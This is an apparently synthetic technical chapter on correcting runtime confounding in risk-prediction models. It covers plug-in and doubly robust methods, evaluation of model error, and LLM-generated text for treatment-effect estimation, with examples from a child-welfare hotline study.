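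This procedure and the plug-in method compute the same average, but the plug-in method does so during training and does not require a model of $p(z \mid v)$. That is a big advantage when $Z$ is a recorded phone call, because predicting one number from a family's history is much easier than generating realistic calls. Drawing values makes more sense when different features are missing for different cases. If each of ten features may or may not be available, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the plug-in method would need a separate second-stage model for each. A single $\mu$ and a good way of drawing the missing values can handle them all.

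### Why the deployed model can be simple

Only the second-stage model is deployed, so $\hat\mu$ doesn't have to be interpretable, even when the deployed model does. For the hotline, the first stage of Coston and colleagues' method used random forests, which average many decision trees and are hard to inspect. Their final model was a LASSO, a linear regression that drops features that contribute little.

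A simple final model doesn't bring back the confounding. In the earlier breakdown of squared error, only the model's distance from $\nu$ depends on the model, so with an accurate $\hat\mu$ and enough data, the second regression finds the simple function closest to $\nu$. A treatment-conditional regression of the same form finds the one closest to $\omega$ among cases that received $a$. A simple model can still increase error. In one simulation by Coston and colleagues, the plug-in method's mean squared error rose from 12.3 to 32.1 when the final model couldn't use squared terms it needed.

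A readable formula can also mislead someone who takes its coefficients at face value. For instance, the coefficient on earlier referrals combines the risk associated with the referrals themselves and any information they provide about the allegation in the call. Anyone can check how the formula turns a family's history into a score, but separating those two contributions requires the first-stage model and the full records.

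## The doubly robust method and its guarantees

Coston and colleagues' main method combines the plug-in method's outcome model with the propensity model used in weighting. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either model is right. When both are somewhat wrong, as is usual, its error depends on the product of their errors, so two fairly good models can produce a very good prediction.

### Correcting the plug-in predictions

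Like the plug-in method, the *doubly robust* method computes a pseudo-outcome for every training case and then fits the pseudo-outcomes on $V$ alone. The difference is that it uses the recorded outcomes to correct the predictions:

$$\hat\varphi = \hat\mu(V,Z) + \frac{\mathbb{1}\{A=a\}}{\hat\pi(V,Z)}\,\big(Y - \hat\mu(V,Z)\big).$$

For a case that received the other decision, the pseudo-outcome is the plug-in prediction. For a case that received $a$, the developer also knows the outcome, so the formula adds the outcome minus the prediction, divided by the propensity. As in weighting, the division lets the difference also represent similar cases that received the other decision.

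In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals, half involve serious allegations. If staff screen a family out, the risk of harm is 0.10 in mild cases and 0.50 in serious ones. Staff screened out 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the serious ones. Suppose both models are exact for mild cases but wrong for serious ones, where the outcome model predicts a risk of 0.40 instead of 0.50 and the propensity model predicts a 0.25 probability of being screened out instead of 0.20.

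| Cases | Number | Pseudo-outcome for each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, screened out, harm followed | 40 | 0.10 + 0.90/0.80 = 1.225 | 49 |
| Mild, screened out, no harm | 360 | 0.10 − 0.10/0.80 = −0.025 | −9 |
| Mild, investigated | 100 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Serious, screened out, harm followed | 50 | 0.40 + 0.60/0.25 = 2.80 | 140 |
| Serious, screened out, no harm | 50 | 0.40 − 0.40/0.25 = −1.20 | −60 |
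| Serious, investigated | 400 | 0.40 | 160 |

The pseudo-outcomes add up to 290, so their average is 0.29. The true value is 0.30. With the same faulty models, the plug-in method gives 0.25 and weighting gives 0.28.

Fixing either model would bring the answer to exactly 0.30. If the propensity model is correct, the corrections add back the 0.10 that the outcome model missed. The corrections average to zero if the outcome model is correct, because the gaps above and below its prediction cancel out regardless of how the formula weights them.

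### The procedure

The version with guarantees uses cross-fitting with three parts of the data:

1. Split the training cases at random into three equal parts.
2. On one part, fit the outcome on $V$ and $Z$ among the cases that received $a$. This gives $\hat\mu$.
3. On another part, fit whether a case received $a$ on $V$ and $Z$, using all the cases. This gives $\hat\pi$.
4. On the remaining part, compute the pseudo-outcomes and fit them on $V$.
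5. Rotate the parts until each has played every role, then average the three models from step 4.

A developer who wants predictions for several decisions repeats the procedure for each one.

### Why the errors multiply

Consider the cases with one particular full record $(v,z)$, and treat $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\pi$ as fixed. A share $\pi$ of these cases received $a$, and their outcomes average $\mu$, so the correction averages $(\pi/\hat\pi)(\mu-\hat\mu)$. The average pseudo-outcome therefore misses $\mu$ by

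$$\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi}(\mu-\hat\mu) + \hat\mu - \mu = \left(\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi}-1\right)(\mu-\hat\mu).$$

For the serious cases in the example, this is $(0.20/0.25 - 1)(0.50 - 0.40) = -0.02$. They make up half the group, so the overall error is −0.01.

The formula also shows when the correction can make a prediction worse. The plug-in method's error is $\hat\mu-\mu$, and the correction multiplies the size of that error by $|\pi/\hat\pi - 1|$. This factor is below 1 as long as $\hat\pi$ is more than half the true propensity. Overestimating a propensity therefore can't make the prediction for that kind of case worse than the plug-in prediction, but estimating it at less than half its true value can. If the propensity model had given 0.05 for the serious cases, the final estimate would have been 0.45, three times as far from the truth as the plug-in method's 0.25.

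Averaging over the withheld features gives the error for the whole group:

$$\hat r(v) = E\left[\frac{(\pi-\hat\pi)(\mu-\hat\mu)}{\hat\pi}\,\middle|\, V=v\right].$$

Coston and colleagues then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product:

$$|\hat r(v)| \le C\,\sqrt{E\big[(\mu-\hat\mu)^2 \mid V=v\big]}\;\sqrt{E\big[(\pi-\hat\pi)^2 \mid V=v\big]}.$$

The constant $C$ is 1 divided by the smallest estimated propensity. Coston and colleagues derive it from positivity, which constrains only the true propensities, so the developer also has to keep the estimated ones away from zero.

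In the example, $C$ is 4 and the bound is exactly 0.01, the size of the actual error. The bound is tight because both models are wrong about the same families. If the outcome model were wrong only about serious cases and the propensity model only about mild ones, the actual error would be zero.

Squaring both sides and averaging over possible training samples gives the product of the two mean squared errors. This requires estimating $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\pi$ on separate parts of the data, so that their errors are independent and the average of the product equals the product of the averages.

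### The theorem and the oracle

The resulting theorem compares the method with the oracle from the plug-in bound, a regression $\tilde\nu$ that has the true $Y^a$ for every case:

$$E\big[(\hat\nu(v)-\nu(v))^2\big] \lesssim E\big[(\tilde\nu(v)-\nu(v))^2\big] + E\big[(\hat\pi-\pi)^2 \mid V=v\big]\;E\big[(\hat\mu-\mu)^2 \mid V=v\big].$$

The developer may use any learning method for $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\pi$, but the second-stage regression must meet the same two stability conditions as in the plug-in bound.

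The plug-in bound contains the full mean squared error of $\hat\mu$. The doubly robust bound multiplies that error by the mean squared error of $\hat\pi$, which can't exceed 1 because propensities lie between 0 and 1. The doubly robust bound is therefore never worse, up to constants.

When the product is smaller than the oracle's error, Coston and colleagues call the method *oracle-efficient*. Up to a constant factor, it then predicts as well as a regression fitted to everyone's outcome under $a$, including the unobserved outcomes.

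That constant can be large. Even with perfect models of $\mu$ and $\pi$, pseudo-outcomes vary more than real outcomes. In the example, $Y^a$ has a variance of 0.21 and the perfect pseudo-outcome has a variance of 0.72, so the method needs about 3.4 times as many cases as the oracle to estimate the group's average equally precisely. If staff had screened out 1% of the serious cases instead of 20%, the method would need about 60 times as many cases as the oracle. The theorem absorbs this difference into the constant behind $\lesssim$, because the stability conditions assume that variables with the same average given $V$ are about equally hard to fit.

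### Kennedy's estimator for treatment effects

The proof relies on a paper by Kennedy on treatment effects. Kennedy has since revised the paper and published it in 2023 under a more cautious title, *Towards Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*. The paper's estimator, the *DR-Learner*, computes a doubly robust pseudo-outcome for each of two decisions, subtracts one from the other, and regresses the difference on the covariates.

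Kennedy gives a simulated example in which the average outcome is a jagged function of one covariate and the treatment has no effect. Fitting a curve to each treatment group and subtracting one from the other produces a complicated but false effect, because the two curves have different errors. The doubly robust estimator reduced the squared bias by a factor of about 100, compared with about 10 for weighting, which also had nearly 20 times the variance of the doubly robust estimator.

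The gain comes from the target being simpler than the functions estimated first. In Kennedy's example, the effect is simple because the complicated parts of the two outcome functions cancel. Under runtime confounding, $\nu$ is simpler than $\mu$ because it depends on fewer features. Kennedy notes that a plug-in estimator would suffice if the effect were no simpler than the outcome functions. The equivalent case under runtime confounding is when the runtime features include nearly the whole record.

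Kennedy credits Mark van der Laan's earlier work from 2006 with the idea of fitting this kind of pseudo-outcome on only some of the covariates. That work gave no specific error bounds for the resulting predictions.

The revised paper changes the theory so that it needs only two parts of the data, one for both nuisance functions and one for the final regression. Two parts are enough because the result concerns how fast errors shrink in probability, and those rates multiply whether or not the errors are independent.

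It also replaces the stability conditions. Using estimated pseudo-outcomes instead of true ones changes the final regression partly through their bias and partly through extra noise. The new condition requires the effect of this noise to become negligible relative to the oracle's error as the estimated pseudo-outcomes approach the true ones. Kennedy proves that the condition holds for all *linear smoothers*, methods whose predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes. These include ordinary linear regression, which the old conditions may exclude, as well as smoothing splines, nearest-neighbour matching and some random forests. The proof does not cover sparse methods such as the LASSO, the final model in the hotline study.

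Finally, the new oracle fits the true pseudo-outcome instead of $Y^a$. The extra variance from small propensities then affects the oracle as well, so the hidden constant disappears. Matching this oracle is a weaker result, but if the method matches it closely enough, the developer can compute confidence intervals for the average outcome as if the pseudo-outcomes were ordinary data.

When the product of errors is too large for the DR-Learner to match its oracle, another estimator may do better. Kennedy gives one for treatment effects that matches the oracle under weaker conditions. *Minimax rates for heterogeneous causal effect estimation* (Kennedy, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) derives the best rate any estimator of these effects could achieve.

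The construction also extends to other targets. *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Incremental Effects* (2022) applies it to policies that shift the odds of treatment instead of fixing a decision, and regresses the pseudo-outcome on a subset of the covariates, as under runtime confounding. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) deals with patients whose treatment changes over time and who may drop out of a study. Its pseudo-outcome is unbiased if either the outcome models are right or the treatment and dropout models are both right.

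### When each method should win

The theorem doesn't specify how large the errors of $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\pi$ will be. Coston and colleagues work this out for two common settings. In the sparse setting, each function is linear and only $k$ of its features have non-zero coefficients. In the smooth setting, the squared error in estimating a function of $p$ features with smoothness $\beta$ from $n$ cases shrinks at the rate given earlier, $e(\beta,p) = n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+p)}$. Subscripts show which function $k$ or $\beta$ describes. The full record has $d$ features, of which $d_V$ are available at runtime.

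| Method | Sparse setting | Smooth setting |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment-conditional regression | $k_\omega^2\sqrt{\frac{\log d_V}{n}} + b(v)^2$ | $e(\beta_\omega, d_V) + b(v)^2$ |
| Plug-in | $k_\nu^2\sqrt{\frac{\log d_V}{n}} + k_\mu^2\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}$ | $e(\beta_\nu, d_V) + e(\beta_\mu, d)$ |
| Doubly robust | $k_\nu^2\sqrt{\frac{\log d_V}{n}} + k_\mu^2 k_\pi^2\frac{\log d}{n}$ | $e(\beta_\nu, d_V) + e(\beta_\mu, d)\,e(\beta_\pi, d)$ |

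For the two-stage methods, the first term is the oracle's error, which depends only on the runtime features. The second term is the error added by estimating functions of the full record.

To see what the smooth rates imply, suppose there are 20 features in all, every function has a smoothness of 2, and the confounding bias is 0.12, as in the example with two decisions. Ignoring constants, the bounds are:

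| Method | 16 runtime features, 10,000 cases | 4 runtime features, 10,000 cases | 4 runtime features, 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment-conditional regression | 0.17 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| Plug-in | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Doubly robust | 0.20 | 0.056 | 0.011 |
| Oracle | 0.16 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

With 16 runtime features, the problem is hard even for the oracle, and the plug-in bound is less than twice the doubly robust one. With 4, the oracle's error is small, the plug-in method's second term dominates, and its bound is four times the doubly robust one. This fits the pattern Coston and colleagues describe. They expect the two methods to perform similarly when $V$ is nearly the whole record, and the doubly robust method to do better when $V$ is much smaller. At the hotline, where $V$ contains the extensive administrative records and is probably most of the full record, the two methods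 performed almost equally.

Coston and colleagues also expect treatment-conditional regression to do well when $V$ is small and there is little confounding. In the table, it has the lowest bound with 10,000 cases, even though a bias of 0.12 isn't small. The doubly robust method has a lower bound only with far more data.

The doubly robust method improves quickly if past decisions depended on few features. Suppose staff had followed a rule based on only four features, and the developer knew which four. With 10,000 cases, the squared error of $\hat\pi$ would then be about 0.01 instead of 0.22, and the product would fall to 0.002, well below the oracle's error of 0.010.

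If $\mu$ and $\pi$ have the same smoothness $s$, the method is oracle-efficient when

$$s \ge \frac{d/2}{1 + d_V/\beta_\nu}.$$

The paper prints $\beta_\mu$ instead of $\beta_\nu$, but the condition it simplifies gives $\beta_\nu$. The requirement is 3.3 with 4 runtime features and 1.1 with 16. So as $V$ shrinks, the method's advantage over the plug-in method grows, but matching the oracle becomes harder because the oracle's task gets easier.

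The sparse rates are less informative. The number of features enters only through a logarithm, so cutting the runtime features from 500 to 50 reduces the oracle's error by only about a fifth. The main difference between the two-stage methods is that the second term shrinks like $1/n$ for the doubly robust method and like $1/\sqrt n$ for the plug-in method. But the doubly robust term also contains $k_\mu^2 k_\pi^2$, which can be enormous. The method is oracle-efficient when

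$$\left(\frac{k_\mu k_\pi}{k_\nu}\right)^2 \lesssim \frac{\sqrt{n\log d_V}}{\log d}.$$

With 10,000 cases and 500 features, 50 of them available at runtime, and with $k_\mu = k_\nu$, this bound allows past decisions to depend on at most five features. In the simulations by Coston and colleagues, decisions depended on dozens of features and the training set had only 1,000 cases, yet the doubly robust method had the lowest error in the LASSO experiments whenever there was confounding. The bound is evidently very loose, partly because it uses a slow error rate for the LASSO. Kennedy uses a faster rate, $k \log d / n$, which requires more assumptions. With that rate, the limit would be about 1,000 features, more than the 500 in the record.

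### Practical problems

Very small propensities cause the most trouble. If staff had screened out 1% of serious cases, then even with perfect models, a screened-out family that came to harm would have a pseudo-outcome of 50.5, and one that did not would have −49.5. A handful of such families could determine the final model. *On Weighted Orthogonal Learners for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2023) derives an error bound for the DR-Learner with powers of the estimated propensity in its denominators, so the bound can be large or even infinite when propensities are close to 0 or 1. Propensities near 1 matter there because an effect involves both decisions, but for $\nu$ only propensities near 0 matter.

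Developers often limit how small an estimated propensity can be. For example, Kennedy's simulations keep the estimates between 0.01 and 0.99. Such a limit harms the doubly robust estimate less than the weighted one, because the outcome model makes up for some of the lost weight. In the earlier example with a 1% propensity and a floor of 0.025, the weighted estimate averaged about 0.21. The doubly robust estimate would average 0.27 with an outcome model that predicts 0.40 for serious cases, and 0.30 with a perfect outcome model.

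Pseudo-outcomes can also fall below 0 or above 1 when the outcome is yes or no, as the table of referrals shows. Ordinary classification software doesn't accept such values, so the developer has to fit them by squared error, as with a numeric outcome. Clipping them to the range from 0 to 1 first brings back bias. In the table, clipping would lower the estimate from 0.29 to 0.26, because it would lower the harmed families' large positive values by more in total than it would raise the other families' negative ones.

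The final predictions may also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and clipping those is safe. The true $\nu(v)$ lies within that range, so moving a prediction of 1.1 to 1 brings it closer to the truth.

Splitting the data three ways leaves little training data for each outcome model when few cases received $a$. In the example, staff screened out 100 serious cases, so each outcome model would be trained on only about 33 of them. Kennedy's two-part version would raise this to about 50. Using all the data at every stage would raise it to 100, but neither theorem covers that approach, and overfitting could make the gaps $Y-\hat\mu$, and therefore the corrections, too small.

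Averaging the models from different rotations can also make the result harder to interpret. An average of linear formulas is still linear but may use more features than any one of them, while an average of decision trees usually can't be written as a small tree.

### When the runtime input is free text

*LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where, unlike in the setting so far, the training data don't include the runtime features. A health insurer might train a model on structured records that contain laboratory results but no patient text, then use it in a chatbot that sees only what patients type about their symptoms. The patient's text $T$ plays the role of $V$, and the record $X$ that of $Z$.

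The target is the average treatment effect among patients who would write the same text. Ma and colleagues assume that the text depends on the record plus some noise, and that this noise is unrelated to the potential outcomes once the record is known. The target is then an average of effects given the full record:

$$E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid T=t] = E\big[\,\mu_1(X) - \mu_0(X) \mid T=t\,\big],$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the outcome regressions with and without treatment. This is the same identity as for $\nu$, applied to both decisions. To use it without any real text, Ma and colleagues have a language model write some:

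1. Fit the outcomes and the propensity on the structured records, and compute the DR-Learner's pseudo-outcome for every patient.
2. Give each patient's record to a language model (GPT-4o mini), which writes a description of roughly 150 to 200 tokens, or word fragments.
3. Convert each description into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, using an older language model called BERT.
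4. Train a small neural network to predict the pseudo-outcome from the embedding.

At prediction time, the system embeds the patient's own message and applies the network. Ma and colleagues prove that the estimate is consistent if either the outcome models or the propensity model is consistent. Their procedure fits both stages on the same patients, so the product bound for split samples doesn't apply directly.

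They tested it on records from the International Stroke Trial, with 19,435 patients, and MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database with 38,597 adults. Both tests were *semi-synthetic*, combining real patient records with simulated outcomes so that the true effects were known. The comparison models learned directly from the generated text without using the records. The table shows a standard measure of the distance between estimated and true effects, where lower is better.

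| | Stroke trial | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| Best comparison model | 0.192 | 0.274 |
| Ma and colleagues' method | 0.116 | 0.179 |
| Best comparison model, text from GPT-3 | 0.216 | 0.299 |
| Ma and colleagues' method, text from GPT-3 | 0.141 | 0.205 |

The method's error was about 40% lower on the stroke data and 35% lower on MIMIC-III. Results barely differed between men and women, or between patients under and over 45.

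These are large improvements, but they probably don't come from removing confounding. The MIMIC-III simulation, as Ma and colleagues describe it, assigns each patient's treatment by coin flip, regardless of the record, and the stroke trial also assigned treatments at random. Without a link between the record and the treatment, there is no confounding, and a model trained on text alone already has the right target. The advantage more likely comes from using the full records to obtain less noisy training values, which is closer to learning with privileged information.

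Ma and colleagues also ran tests with stronger "confounding". In one version, they made the treatment effect vary more with the record, which creates no confounding if treatment is still assigned at random. They describe another version in which the record does influence treatment, which would be a real test, but they don't clearly separate its results from the rest.

#### Does generated text resemble what patients write?

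The network learns the average effect among patients for whom the *language model* would write a given text. This equals the target only if real patients with similar records would write similar text. Suppose the language model mentions a racing heart for everyone with a pulse above 100, while real patients mention it only above 130. The network would then treat a real complaint of a racing heart as a sign of a milder problem than the patient has.

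The benchmark can't detect this kind of error because a language model also generated the test descriptions. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that real and generated text may differ, and suggest adapting the generated text if some real examples are available. They also recommend having medical experts check it.

Their samples show why checking is needed. In one description, a 65-year-old woman's haematocrit, the share of her blood made up of red cells, is called "elevated" at 29.55%, which is well below normal. Another, written from a prompt asking for a plain paragraph, lists every laboratory value in the record. A patient without test results could not write that, and if the text repeats the whole record, nothing is missing at runtime. A third prompt asks how the patient would describe the symptoms, and its output is much more plausible. For a 76-year-old man with a pulse of 143, it mentions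 tiredness, thirst and a heart that feels "like it's racing".

Real messages can also contain useful information that the record lacks, such as when the pain began or whether anyone is at home to help. A language model given only the record can't supply this information, so the network never learns what such details imply for treatment.

The identity behind the earlier method for runtime confounding doesn't require $V$ to be a column in a table. If a clinic stored patients' messages alongside their records, the embedded message could serve as $V$ and the record as $Z$, and the original procedure would work without any generated text. Ma and colleagues say the method doesn't fit their setting because it requires a known, fixed set of runtime features and can't handle a change from tables to text, but the obstacle is that their setting lacks training cases that include text.

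## Measuring performance when most outcomes under the decision are unseen

Developers usually choose between trained models by comparing each model's predictions with the recorded outcomes of held-out cases and keeping the model with the smallest error. Under runtime confounding, this can lead them to keep the wrong model. Outcomes under decision $a$ are recorded only for the cases that received it, and people chose those cases partly using information the model lacks.

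In the example of 1,000 referrals with the same history, staff screened out 500 families, and harm followed in 90 of them. Treatment-conditional regression predicts a risk of 0.18, while the correct prediction is 0.30. On the screened-out families, the biased prediction has the lower mean squared error, at 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148, compared with 0.148 + $0.12^2$ = 0.162 for the correct one. If staff had screened out all 1,000 families, harm would have followed in 300, and the correct prediction would have had the lower error, at 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.210, compared with 0.224 for the biased one.

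Among cases that received $a$, the prediction with the smallest squared error is $\omega(v)$, so a model scores best by reproducing the confounding bias, no matter how large the test set is. The same problem arises when developers tune a model on these cases, for example to set the penalty in a LASSO. Boyer therefore recommends using a corrected error measure at every step of model selection.

Testing a model against everyone's recorded outcome can mislead, because many of those outcomes followed the other decision. In one of Boyer's simulations, about half the people start a treatment that lowers the outcome, and the aim is to predict outcomes without it. On recorded outcomes, a model that ignored treatment had an error of 2.9, and a model weighted to predict untreated outcomes had an error of 5.5. If nobody had been treated, their errors would have been 3.6 and 1.0, respectively.

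### Estimating the error over all cases

Let $f$ be any model that uses only the runtime features. The developer wants to know $E[(Y^a - f(V))^2]$, its average squared error if every case received $a$. This squared error behaves like an outcome, since the developer can compute it for cases that received $a$ but not for the rest. The derivation of $\nu$ therefore carries over. Define the *error regression* as

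$$\eta(v,z) = E\big[(Y^a - f(V))^2 \mid V=v, Z=z\big] = E\big[(Y - f(V))^2 \mid V=v, Z=z, A=a\big],$$

where the second equality uses training ignorability and consistency. Averaging $\eta(V,Z)$ over all the test cases gives the error the developer wants.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues had used doubly robust estimates for measures such as recall, and Coston and colleagues adapted the approach to squared error. For each test case $i$, they compute

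$$\phi_i = \hat\eta(V_i,Z_i) + \frac{\mathbb{1}\{A_i=a\}}{\hat\pi(V_i,Z_i)}\Big[(Y_i - f(V_i))^2 - \hat\eta(V_i,Z_i)\Big],$$

and average the results. This is the pseudo-outcome from the doubly robust method with the squared error in place of the outcome. As before, the estimate is consistent if either $\hat\eta$ or $\hat\pi$ is right. Boyer proves this for a general class of error measures and stresses that $f$ itself can be a poor model. For a yes-or-no outcome he also avoids modelling squared errors directly, because $\eta = \mu(1-f)^2 + (1-\mu)f^2$ and a model of $\mu$ is enough.

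Suppose the evaluator's models make the same errors as in the earlier doubly robust example. For serious cases, the outcome model estimates 0.40 instead of 0.50, and the propensity model estimates 0.25 instead of 0.20.

| How the developer estimates the error | Biased prediction, 0.18 | Correct prediction, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test on screened-out families | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Error regression alone | 0.192 | 0.190 |
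| Weighting alone | 0.189 | 0.181 |
| Doubly robust | 0.218 | 0.206 |
| True error if staff screened out everyone | 0.224 | 0.210 |

All three corrected estimates rank the models correctly, though the error regression alone does so only narrowly. The doubly robust estimates are by far the closest to the true values.

#### The confidence interval

The interval requires cross-fitting $\hat\pi$ and $\hat\eta$ on two halves of the test data. With $N$ test cases in all, the 95% interval is

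$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{var}(\phi)}{N}}.$$

This formula accounts for sampling error but not for errors in $\hat\pi$ and $\hat\eta$, which bias the average by roughly the product of their sizes. If each error shrinks faster than $N^{-1/4}$, the product shrinks faster than $N^{-1/2}$, the rate at which the interval narrows. In a large test set, the bias is then negligible relative to the interval's width.

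Comparing two models by checking whether their intervals overlap wastes information, because both are tested on the same families and much of the noise is common to both estimates. With exact nuisance functions and 1,000 test referrals, the interval is 0.189 to 0.231 for the correct prediction and 0.191 to 0.258 for the biased one, so the two overlap heavily. If the developer instead subtracts one model's $\phi_i$ from the other's for each family, the interval for the difference is 0.002 to 0.027, which excludes zero.

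### Calibration, recall and ranking

Squared error is hard to interpret on its own, so developers usually report other measures too. Coston, Mishler and colleagues show that several of them need only the ordinary pseudo-outcome $\hat\varphi_i$, the stand-in for $Y_i^a$ that the doubly robust method uses in training. Suppose an agency flags every case above some score, and let $F_i=1$ for flagged cases. Then

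$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i F_i\,\hat\varphi_i}{\sum_i \hat\varphi_i}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i F_i\,\hat\varphi_i}{\sum_i F_i}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\sum_i F_i\,(1-\hat\varphi_i)}{\sum_i (1-\hat\varphi_i)}.$$

Among families who would come to harm, recall is the share that the agency flags. Precision is the share of flagged families who would come to harm. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, harm would follow in about 20% of the cases with a score near 0.20. To check this, the developer averages $\hat\varphi_i$ over the cases in each range of scores. In the example, the biased model looks perfectly calibrated on the screened-out families because harm followed in 18% of them, as predicted, but averaging the pseudo-outcomes over all 1,000 families gives 30%.

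The *AUC*, or area under the ROC curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Boyer derives a version for outcomes under decision $a$. One of his estimators takes every pair of cases that received $a$, one with the outcome and one without, and gives the pair the weight

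$$\frac{1}{\hat\pi(V_i,Z_i)\,\hat\pi(V_j,Z_j)}.$$

These weights can get large quickly. Two cases with propensities of 0.2 form a pair that counts 25 times.

In the earlier county, half of the 2,000 referrals have a lighter history and a risk of 0.10 if screened out. The correct model scores these referrals 0.10 and the other half 0.30. Counting ties as half, its AUC is 0.58 on the screened-out families but would be 0.66 if staff screened out everyone, so the ordinary test on screened-out families makes the model look worse than it is.

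But the biased model scores the two histories 0.18 and 0.10, in the same order, so its true AUC is also 0.66. A corrected AUC can't be used to detect confounding bias that leaves the ranking unchanged. If staff compare scores with a fixed threshold, the developer also needs to check calibration.

### The simulations

Coston and colleagues compared treatment-conditional regression, the plug-in method and the doubly robust method on simulated data in which they knew $\nu$, so they could measure each model's squared distance from $\nu(V)$ without the noise in individual outcomes.

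Every simulated case had 500 features, most of them irrelevant. In the main experiment, 400 were available at runtime and 25 of these mattered. The number of withheld features that mattered, $k_z$, ranged from 0 to 45. With no correlation between features, the outcome regression and propensity were

$$\mu = \sum_{i=1}^{25} V_i + \sum_{i=1}^{k_z} Z_i, \qquad \pi = 1 - \sigma\!\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{25} V_i + \sum_{i=1}^{k_z} Z_i}{\sqrt{25+k_z}}\right),$$

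where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. High-risk cases were thus less likely to receive the baseline decision $a$, as when staff intervene in the worst cases. For each setting, Coston and colleagues ran 300 simulations with 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases.

With the LASSO at every stage, treatment-conditional regression did well when $k_z$ was small and got steadily worse as $k_z$ grew. The doubly robust method had the lowest error at every non-zero level of confounding. Coston and colleagues then fixed $k_z$ at 20 and varied the number of runtime features. The doubly robust method was again best for every number of runtime features, and treatment-conditional regression also did well when there were few. The plug-in method improved less with few runtime features because its first stage still uses all 500 features.

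They also let each withheld feature correlate with a runtime feature. As the correlation rose, every method's error fell, and the doubly robust method still had the lowest error until perfect correlation removed the confounding.

#### When the usual practice held up

Random forests gave different results from the LASSO. Their errors were much higher and rose only slightly as confounding increased. Treatment-conditional regression was the best method when confounding was low and about as good as the doubly robust method when confounding was high. When few features were available at runtime, it did significantly better than both alternatives. Coston and colleagues explain that the forests estimated all the functions so poorly that confounding bias made little difference.

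That explanation is plausible because the true functions were sums of a few dozen of the 500 features, which suits the LASSO but not a forest. It also implies that the usual practice should fall behind with more data. In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Coston and colleagues, a referee called the forest result odd and regretted that no experiment with larger samples confirmed this prediction.

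The same referee called treatment-conditional regression a straw man. The referee had never heard of anyone dropping known confounders because they would be unavailable at prediction time, and suspected that the plug-in method was already widespread. If so, the two-stage methods should be compared with each other, and the gaps between them are smaller.

#### When the final model is too simple

In another experiment, half of the runtime features were the squares of the other half, and the outcome depended on both. Coston and colleagues compared a final model that could use all the runtime features with one that could not use the squares, as might happen if an agency insisted on a simple formula. In both versions, the first-stage models could use all the features.

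| Mean squared error from $\nu$ | Final model can use the squares | Final model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment-conditional regression | 16.64 | 35.52 |
| Plug-in | 12.32 | 32.09 |
| Doubly robust | 11.10 | 31.33 |

Errors roughly double or triple under the restriction, which sets a minimum error for every method. The outcome depends on twelve squared terms, each with a variance of 2, so a model without them can't have an error below 24. Including this minimum in the totals makes the choice of method look less important than it is. After subtracting it, the errors are about 11.5, 8.1 and 7.3, and the doubly robust method keeps about the same proportional lead as before.

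The average errors also don't show where the models fail. Treatment-conditional regression underestimated risk at every predicted value, as the theory implies. The two-stage methods also underestimated it at high predicted values, and all three methods made their largest errors on the riskiest cases. Coston and colleagues don't explain why. One likely cause is that the LASSO shrinks coefficients, which pulls extreme predictions towards the average.

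#### A test of the evaluation method

A referee had also complained that the submitted paper never checked whether its confidence intervals were accurate. An appendix to the final version checks them with 30 relevant features withheld. Coston and colleagues trained the three models once, then used 10,000 cases with known outcomes to find each model's true error in predicting $Y^a$. The errors were 77.5 for treatment-conditional regression, 74.1 for the plug-in method and 72.7 for the doubly robust method. About 57.5 of each error comes from the withheld features and random noise, which no model restricted to $V$ could remove.

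They then ran the evaluation procedure on 100 realistic test sets of 2,000 cases, using only the outcomes that the simulated decisions would reveal. The 95% interval contained the true error 94 times for the doubly robust model and 93 times for the plug-in model. The procedure picked the doubly robust model, which was the best, 81% of the time, the plug-in model 14% of the time, and treatment-conditional regression, the confounded model, 5% of the time. A test set of 2,000 cases was too small to separate the doubly robust and plug-in models reliably.

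### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues applied the methods to over 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline, predicting whether a family would be offered services if staff screened the call in. They withheld race and the allegations at prediction time. The calls concerned more than 70,000 children, whom the researchers split into training and test sets, keeping siblings together. They used about 27,000 children for training and 50,000 for testing. The test share was unusually large because they wanted precise estimates of error.

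| Method | Estimated mean squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment-conditional regression | 0.290 | 0.287–0.293 |
| Plug-in | 0.249 | 0.246–0.251 |
| Doubly robust | 0.248 | 0.245–0.250 |

The two-stage methods clearly beat the usual practice. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow because siblings' outcomes are related, but the gap of about 0.04 is more than ten times the intervals' half-width.

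The doubly robust method barely beat the plug-in method, as expected when the runtime features make up most of the record. An agency in this position could reasonably train with the simpler plug-in method and use the propensity model only for evaluation.

The models' absolute errors are less encouraging. Giving every family a probability of 0.5 would produce a squared error of 0.25 on a yes-or-no outcome. Treatment-conditional regression, the usual practice, is clearly worse than that. The two-stage models barely differ from it, so the evidence that they did well is weaker than the evidence that the usual practice did badly. They may still help set priorities, because squared error alone doesn't show how well a model ranks families.

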